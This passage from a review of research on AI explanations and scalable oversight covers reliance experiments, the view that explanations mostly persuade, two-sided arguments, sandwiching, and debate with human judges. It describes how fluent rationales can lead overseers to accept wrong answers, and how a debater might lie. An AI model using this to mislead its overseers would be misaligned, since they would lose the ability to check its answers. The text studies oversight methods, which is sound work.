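A decision that is hard for one person may be easy for another, which a score based on group agreement ignores. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), a second team with the same first author, therefore measured difficulty for each person in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They recorded the brain activity of 34 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals from the scalp. Harder mental work tends to strengthen slow theta waves at the front of the head and weaken alpha waves further back, so the researchers used the ratio of the two to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload.

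Participants looked at 240 images distorted by noise and had six seconds to say which of four objects each one showed. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and could change their own. For half the images, a heatmap also marked the regions that had most influenced the AI.

Under high workload, the odds that people resisted wrong advice were about a tenth of those under low workload. Their readiness to take correct advice did not change significantly. So when a decision was hard, people became worse at judging when to defer, rather than simply deferring more. A person and the AI together outperformed either alone only when workload was low. Heatmaps had no significant effect on any of these measures at either level of workload.

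Zhang and colleagues suggest that heatmaps rarely reveal errors because they often cover a sensible part of the image even when the AI names the wrong object. A heatmap might help a person notice a small aircraft hidden by noise, but such cases were probably too rare to affect the results.

The findings on hard images fit the view that people can check only what they could nearly answer themselves. Highlights appeared to help in the biography experiment, but heatmaps showed no similar benefit on easy images. This may be because participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's and seldom gave up a correct one on easy images, which left few errors to prevent. The image experiment also had only 34 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

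### Why explanations need human intuition

Chenhao Tan and several colleagues have developed a more general account of what overseers need to know, which distinguishes emulation tasks from discovery tasks (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020). In an emulation task, such as recognising objects in photographs, a model learns to imitate human judgment, and people's labels define the right answer. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the right answer doesn't depend on human judgment, and the model may find patterns that people don't know. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives two more examples of discovery tasks, predicting the popularity of a tweet and predicting the effect of a medical treatment.

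Tan also draws on psychological research holding that explaining takes deeper understanding than predicting. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. An overseer may therefore know the answer to a question but judge the reasons for it poorly.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that, for a single decision, the usual explanations cannot help an overseer who has no intuitions about the task. Let *f* be the rule that gives the right answer for each case and *g* the model's rule, so that the model errs on case *x* when *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). Most methods compute the explanation from *g* alone, for example by finding the words that most affected the model's output. Such an explanation gives an overseer who already has the case and the model's answer more information about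 *g* but none about *f*, and so none about whether the two differ. The proof assumes that the model has already given its best answer. It is similar to a proof by Guo, Ustun and Hullman that a perfectly rational overseer gains nothing from such explanations.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an alien who sorts articles by topic without knowing any human language. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of letters with sport, but can't tell whether the connection is sound. Human readers can judge this because they know what basketball is. The explanation helps them by reminding them which features should matter and how.

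Intuition can mislead overseers too, especially on discovery tasks. In a well-known set of real and fake reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay are less likely to mention specific details such as the street. Overseers who see "Chicago" highlighted may think the word is irrelevant and reject a correct answer. An explanation could also teach them the pattern, and Lai and colleagues built tutorials to do this.

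To test the role of intuition, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers made up the model's predictions and explanations. For 106 participants, they renamed age and education "feature A" and "feature B", which left these people little to reason from. They agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names.

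Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. When the model's prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% of the time if it highlighted age. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed at most 25% of the time. Changing the explanation shifted agreement by 7 points, while changing the prediction shifted it by about 60 or more. People mostly compared the AI's answer with their own and paid much less attention to its reasons. The experiment can't show whether participants caught errors, because the cases were invented and had no right answers.

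### Tasks that people know little about

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 others to predict whether spruce/fir was the main tree type in an area. In a pilot, 83% of people said they knew more about the reoffending task. Each participant made 32 predictions, saw a model's predictions with one of four kinds of explanation or with none, and could then revise their own. In the reoffending task, two of the four kinds slightly improved people's ability to trust the model when it deserved trust, but none did in the forest task.

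This supports the idea that overseers need some knowledge to benefit from explanations, but it also suggests that they need not be close to knowing the answer. Nobody can know whether a particular defendant will reoffend, so a rough sense of which facts matter was apparently enough for explanations to help a little. The comparison is weaker evidence about difficulty because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a task can be easy or hard regardless of how much people know about the field.

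Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to identify fake hotel reviews, in the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while a simple classifier was right 87% of the time. People who saw the classifier's answer reached 61.9%, and people who also saw highlights shaded by importance reached 72.5%. If people can use explanations only for decisions they could nearly make alone, the gain from the highlights must have another cause.

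Participants with highlights followed the classifier 78.7% of the time. Under the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues, an overseer who followed it that often but could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have an accuracy of 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.787 = 71.2%, close to the 72.5% that participants achieved. Nearly all of their success therefore came from following a good classifier often. A plain statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate led to slightly higher accuracy than highlights did, at 74.6%, although it gave people nothing to check.

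### How far the evidence reaches

Zhang and colleagues caution against generalising from one task and one style of explanation. Highlights are especially unlikely to help, because they point to words the overseer has already read and add no knowledge of the subject. A rationale might supply the missing comparison, such as which sign would let a doctor distinguish two diseases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI systems should support hard decisions with material from the field, such as references to medical literature.

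*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides some evidence that written rationales help. In its experiment, the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher with a rationale, with a confidence interval from no effect to a 33% increase. The rationales' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain may have little to do with people getting better at telling the two apart. The 16% figure is also an average over the whole experiment, so it doesn't show whether rationales help on the hardest decisions.

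The biographies covered only part of the range of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues give the highest difficulty score as 0.66 in one place and 0.611 in another, so even on the hardest biography about half of the people agreed on one profession. They suggest, by extrapolation, that highlights might increase overreliance further on harder decisions, and they cite the hotel reviews as consistent with this. But in the hotel reviews the extra reliance raised accuracy, because the classifier was much better than the participants.

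Another weakness is that the score measures agreement rather than knowledge. If 90% of people confidently choose the same wrong profession, the biography scores 0.125 and counts as easy. Zhang and colleagues chose this design deliberately, and it did not distort their easy group, since people sorted 93% of those biographies correctly without AI. The flaw would matter more in real oversight, where a whole field can share a mistaken belief. Overseers would then compare the AI's answer with their own firm but wrong one, and would accept it if it repeated their mistake and reject it if it didn't.

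The benefit of highlights on easy biographies, if real, contradicts the common claim that explanations add little on tasks people do easily. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect there, because people could make these decisions themselves. The theorem from Chen and colleagues implies the same, since someone who knows the right answer can see without help that the AI's answer differs. But people chose the wrong profession far more often after the AI had suggested it, and highlights reversed only about half of that increase. The participants may not have noticed the AI's influence. In an optional survey, 91 of them rated how much they had thought about the AI's wrong answers, and neither difficulty nor highlights made a significant difference to the ratings. Participants also earned only a penny for each right answer. In the maze studies, a small bonus led to more overreliance, so overseers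 with more at stake might make fewer such mistakes and gain less from highlights.

Zhang and colleagues see a use for highlights in large volumes of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. Suppose an AI makes a million of these decisions and gets 2% wrong. If highlights led overseers to accept 13% of the wrong answers instead of 21%, and just as many of the right ones as before, overseers would catch 1,600 more of the 20,000 errors. Their overall accuracy would rise by only 0.16 percentage points, too little for most experiments to detect.

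## The view that explanations mostly persuade

Highlights add no knowledge of the subject, so they unsurprisingly help little with hard decisions. Rationales add some, but sceptics doubt that this makes them safer. They argue that overseers who cannot verify an answer treat the explanation as a reason to accept it, and that a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

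Bayes' rule shows what the view implies. An overseer who finds an explanation convincing should update as follows:

odds that the answer is right = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one).

Suppose the AI is right half the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 1 before the overseer reads the explanation. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, seeing one raises the odds to 2 to 1. If the figure is 80% for both, the odds stay at 1 to 1, and an overseer who accepts whatever sounds convincing accepts more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

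In the strictest form of this view, an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of points, *u*. The explanation's worth, *p*Δ*a* + (1 − *p*)Δ*r*, is then (2*p* − 1)*u*, which is zero when half of the AI's answers are wrong. Experiments with equal numbers of right and wrong answers therefore test the view well, because persuasion alone can't raise accuracy in them.

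### Origin in experiments with an AI no better than people

By 2021, several experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have appeared to help them.

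They therefore picked examples on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Some workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from a classifier that was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. Both systems were far weaker than current ones. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation, either highlights on the reviews or short rationales for the law questions. No automatic method could write usable rationales at the time, so a researcher adapted them from a test-preparation book.

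On beer reviews, people scored 82% without the AI, 89% with its answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. In none of the three tasks did explanations significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the AI is right 84% of the time, this requires the drop on wrong answers to be about five times as large as the rise on right ones. Taken at face value, that ratio is worse than the strict view predicts, but the estimate is rough because the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews.

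Fok and Weld, two members of the team, later blamed such failures on explanations that nobody could verify. Better rationales may also have different effects. In a 2026 study by Cohen and colleagues, rationales from ChatGPT-5 helped students answering law-school questions accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones.

### The exam study

Palod and colleagues designed their exam study for conditions where persuasion should be strongest, when overseers can follow an argument but seldom solve the problem. The study had five groups of 25 people, and half of the answers they judged were wrong. One group saw only DeepSeek R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace by another model, a rationale for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn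 at random from a larger set.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

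Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and rationales are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only rationales raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points. Traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones by 14.6 points. Summaries, like arguments for and against, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

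The sensitivity measure *d′*, calculated from the same acceptance rates, was 0.16 for people who saw only the answer. It was 0.39 with summaries, 0.44 with rationales, 0.54 with arguments for and against, and 0.57 with traces. Discrimination was poor in every group but worst without an explanation.

The paper also states that traces and rationales increased "false trust", its name for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the table, that share is highest for people who saw no explanation. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it would mean that explanations helped the people who saw them.

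The study is too small to settle the matter, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these results. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With samples this small, two groups must differ by 13 or 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and by more if each person's judgments tend to go the same way. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers with traces and rationales are that large, and they barely reach the threshold. The 3.8-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers, which is the main evidence for persuasion, could easily be chance, and so could the 7.3-point fall with arguments for and against.

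Traces may have helped partly because participants took a muddled one as a sign that something was wrong. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

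### Results by familiarity with the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The next table gives the accuracy of their judgments. The paper doesn't report how many judgments each figure is based on, so the numbers in brackets are estimates that fit all of its published percentages.

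| Shown with the answer | "I know it" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Rationale for the answer | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

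People who knew the answer did best with no explanation. Every kind of explanation helped people who could not solve the problem, though rationales helped by less than 5 points. If explanations only persuaded, the second group should have gained nothing. The results fit the common claim that explanations add little on easy tasks and more on harder ones. They are also some evidence against the idea that people can check only what they could nearly answer themselves.

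These results are uncertain. In the first column, arguments for and against seem much worse than rationales, but the difference is only two judgments out of 13. People who saw only the answer claimed to know it far more often than anyone else, even though they were asked before any explanation appeared, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who could not solve the problem and saw no explanation did slightly worse than chance, which may make the explanations look better than they are. The largest gain among people who could not solve the problem was 12 points, with traces, and its margin of error is about 16.

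Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against to people who are unsure of a problem. Accuracy among people who thought they might solve the problem was indeed highest with these arguments. It was 16.6 points higher than with the bare answer, the clearest difference in the table. Traces did slightly better than the arguments among people who could not solve the problem.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

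To produce the two-sided explanations, the researchers asked DeepSeek V3 for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and as many on why it might be wrong. They compare this to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. (Unlike debate, this takes only one system.)

In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case for its answer works through the solution by symmetry and integration by parts. The case against it lists mistakes someone might make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to another of the four options, but never identifies one that R1 did make. A careful reader might take the weak objections as a sign that the answer is right, while a less careful one might notice only that there are objections.

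Showing people arguments for and against an answer, rather than a trace, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.1 points and of right answers by 7.3. Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of error is. With an AI that is right half the time, showing both sides is better if accepting a wrong answer is even slightly worse than rejecting a right one. If people responded the same way to an AI that is right 90% of the time, showing both sides would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

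An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims about facts on Wikipedia. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players try to fool one another. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly after reading relevant passages. It was the model behind ChatGPT at the time and is much weaker than current models.

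| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and rationale | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People with ChatGPT's rationale were about as accurate overall as people with the passages (74% against 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Many said that the rationale looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. No group saw the verdict without the rationale, so some or all of the harm may have come from the verdict, though the result is often taken as evidence that wrong explanations mislead people.

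Showing people arguments both for and against removed most of this harm and much of the benefit. Compared with a verdict and rationale, the paired arguments raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. On these figures, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. They also did no better than the passages. Unlike the exam study, this experiment did not show people the AI's own verdict beside the two arguments, which may explain part of the loss.

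One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins, with 2,326. The model argued for the claim by repeating that he ranks third, and against it by correctly placing him fifth, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between the two arguments without looking up the ranking. In other cases the model could not make a case for the false side. About 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were that both arguments supported the same answer.

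Bansal and colleagues had also tried explaining the two most likely answers, but this did not significantly change accuracy compared with explaining only the AI's choice. They then built a version that explained both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, this made people less willing to follow the AI in those cases, but it did not significantly raise their accuracy.

### Stronger evidence for persuasion

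*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* offers the sceptics their best support. Its 308 participants answered yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The AI was wrong half the time, and each participant saw its answers with and without explanations, and with and without links to sources.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy |
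|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. With links, the figures were 6.5 and 8.7. Average accuracy rose by 3 points in one case and fell by 1 in the other, which is close to the zero that the strict view predicts. Explanations also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, whether the answer was right or wrong. (People accepted more wrong answers than right ones without any help because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers.)

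Length can have the same effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, which people could not see, was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs.

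In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a single sentence with no reasons. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They picked the right answer from a pair 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now old, and both percentages are low partly because the researchers assigned phrases such as "I am sure" without matching them to the model's confidence.

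When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can evidently help readers judge an answer they cannot check, provided its wording reflects the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, though, this did not help people choose better answers, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know which one to choose instead.

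Explanations do not always persuade people. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Across answers with and without links, people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations and about 73% of those with none. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, readers who know nothing about a subject can often see that two statements contradict each other.

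People find it harder to notice what an explanation leaves out than what it gets wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgment about an everyday scene, with step-by-step reasoning written by an AI. They had edited some of the reasoning to add a flaw. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations that contained a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Contradictions and inventions made people agree less with the AI's verdict, while missing steps made little difference. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning the researchers examined from six models.

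A confident tone cut the odds that people reported an error by almost 40% compared with a neutral one. That estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so people may simply have reported fewer errors in both. Park and colleagues had no group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so their experiment shows which flaws people notice but not whether explanations do more good than harm. Moral questions also don't have agreed answers the way exam questions do.

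### When overseers can open the evidence

The sceptics' claim is about overseers who cannot verify an answer, and persuasion seems to weaken when they can. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they ignored the links, and 19.5% if they had none. People chose whether to open a link, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9%.

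A fact-checking experiment made the evidence easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. The AI, a mid-sized open model, was wrong on half of the claims. Everyone saw its verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open two documents on the same screen. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

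| Shown with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Account of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and they did not vary significantly between right and wrong verdicts. The rationale raised both rates by 3 or 4 points, so it may have persuaded people slightly. But every group told right verdicts from wrong ones far better than the participants in the exam study did. Explanations also led people to read less, without making them do measurably worse. Among those who saw only the certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those with a rationale and 55% of those with an account of the uncertainty.

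Warren and colleagues attribute this result to the evidence participants were given. Some participants wrote that the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, which they could do because they had the documents to compare. But the experiment can't confirm that the evidence made the difference, because every group had it. The claims may also have been easier to judge than exam problems, and participants could choose to do more research without having to do any. The researchers had also told everyone to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, an assurance real fact-checkers seldom have.

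## The view that opposing arguments let people judge what they cannot solve

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other, with each rewarded only for winning, so that people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. A judge who can't verify a long explanation may still be able to verify its weakest step, and the opposing system has an incentive to point to that step because doing so helps it win. A single system that argues both for and against its own answer has no such incentive to find the best objection.

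### The reasoning behind debate

In the debate method proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, systems that play well will tell the truth, because their opponents would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They intend debate mainly for training. Once the systems have learned to answer honestly, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

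Their everyday example is choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The traveller may change their mind after each statement, so the debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the verdict. A full justification would compare every destination on every point, but a debate between strong players follows a single line of argument through that comparison.

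Debate can also settle questions that a single drawn path cannot, such as which route through a maze is the shortest. In a debate, Alice would draw the route she claims is shortest, and Bob would win if he drew a shorter one. The judge would only have to compare the two lengths.

The same idea has a precise form in the theory of computation. A problem in NP can be written as "is there an *x* that passes the check?" Adding an opponent's reply changes the question to "is there an *x* that passes the check whatever *y* the opponent produces?", and each further turn adds another layer. Irving and colleagues prove that, if debates can be longer for larger problems, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe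 they go far beyond NP. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game out. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

### A long count narrowed to one number

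Their clearest example is a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Checking one number is easy, but checking them all may take far too long. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count between the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way.

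| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, 2 from 13 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, 1 from 15 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. At each step the judge only had to confirm that her two counts added up to the previous one. A range of about a trillion numbers would take 40 splits and would still end with a single number to check. If Alice's first count is right, she can give true counts at every step, and Bob ends up disputing a true count.

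This works only because Bob knows which half contains the error. If he didn't, he would have to guess at every split, and the debate would probably end on a number that Alice had described correctly.

### Imitating a superhuman system

Researchers imitate the oversight of a superhuman system by having people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) called for work on models that already surpass people at a particular task, or could. In an approach called sandwiching, the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether they succeeded. For example, someone who has read only a paper's abstract might supervise a model that has read the whole paper.

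*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people who questioned an AI assistant achieved complementary performance, was an early test of sandwiching. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and doubt that this was oversight. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and taken the assistant's word for the rest. That strategy can beat both partners, but it stops working once the model knows everything its overseers know. (People may also have talked longer about the harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

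Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions meant to be difficult without specialist knowledge, and told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Reading GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it did not help people overall, but did help them when GPT-4 was wrong.

Sandwiching is also inherently limited because the non-experts lack knowledge that other people have and could in principle explain to them, while a superhuman system might rely on concepts that nobody has.

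### Debates about a hidden text

In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs, which could see the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels.

Experiments with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of argument did not help people answer questions about long documents. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from the text and let judges, who could see little of it, take part in the discussion. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. They gave probabilities instead of verdicts, so they could express doubt when a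 debate did not help them decide.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges without access to the text reached up to 88% accuracy. Consultancy got worse as the models improved, because judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant whether or not it was right. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the text.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones, including on mathematics, programming and logic tasks where the judge had the same information as the stronger models. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

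Much of the early success therefore probably came from retrieval. Two debaters who have read a text will quote the passage that settles the question, and a judge who sees it can answer. This helps people oversee an AI that has read more than they have, but it is little evidence of whether a judge can assess reasoning that they could not have done themselves.

### Two recent studies with human judges

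Two later experiments tested people on factual claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-expert judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and then gave up on them. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

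In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, debated the claims, and participants could question them between rounds. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in either study.

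| Study | Arrangement | Judgments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Carro and colleagues had 507 participants, but their main result comes from only 92 of them. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). The final score of 57.6% is less impressive, because more than half of the gain only brought judges up to chance (50%), and the 95% interval, from about 47% to 68%, includes chance.

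In the study's other experiments, another 232 people judged a debate in the same way before discussing it with others. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The confidence interval around the 58.6% is about 53% to 64%, which is above chance, but not by much.

The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the group of 92, judges abandoned 35% of their wrong answers after a debate and only 11% of their right ones. After consultancy, they abandoned 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones. Consultancy changed judges' minds at least as often as debate did, but they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy.

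People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgments were right when people rated their confidence at 85 or more, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. An organisation could accept those and send the rest for further review. In another group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same development. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether they had learned anything they could use on the new question.

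The weaker AI models that judged the same debates gained little. The facts were probably in many models' training data, so their scores started high and had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give some AI judges a false belief, with mixed results. AI judges can still do better than people. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o scored 78.5% when it judged debates in the role of the human participants, who scored 70.1%.

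### What the comparison with consultancy leaves out

The judges in the COVID-19 study were already 13 points above chance before the debate, which added about 7 points and brought them to 20. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy was significant overall. Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, which measures error in probability judgments (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

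The lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. From the published results, judges sided with a consultant who was right 83.9% of the time and with one who was wrong 62.6% of the time. The consultant was right in about half of the sessions, which produced the accuracy of 60.0%. If *p* is the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, the judges' accuracy is

0.839*p* + 0.374(1 − *p*).

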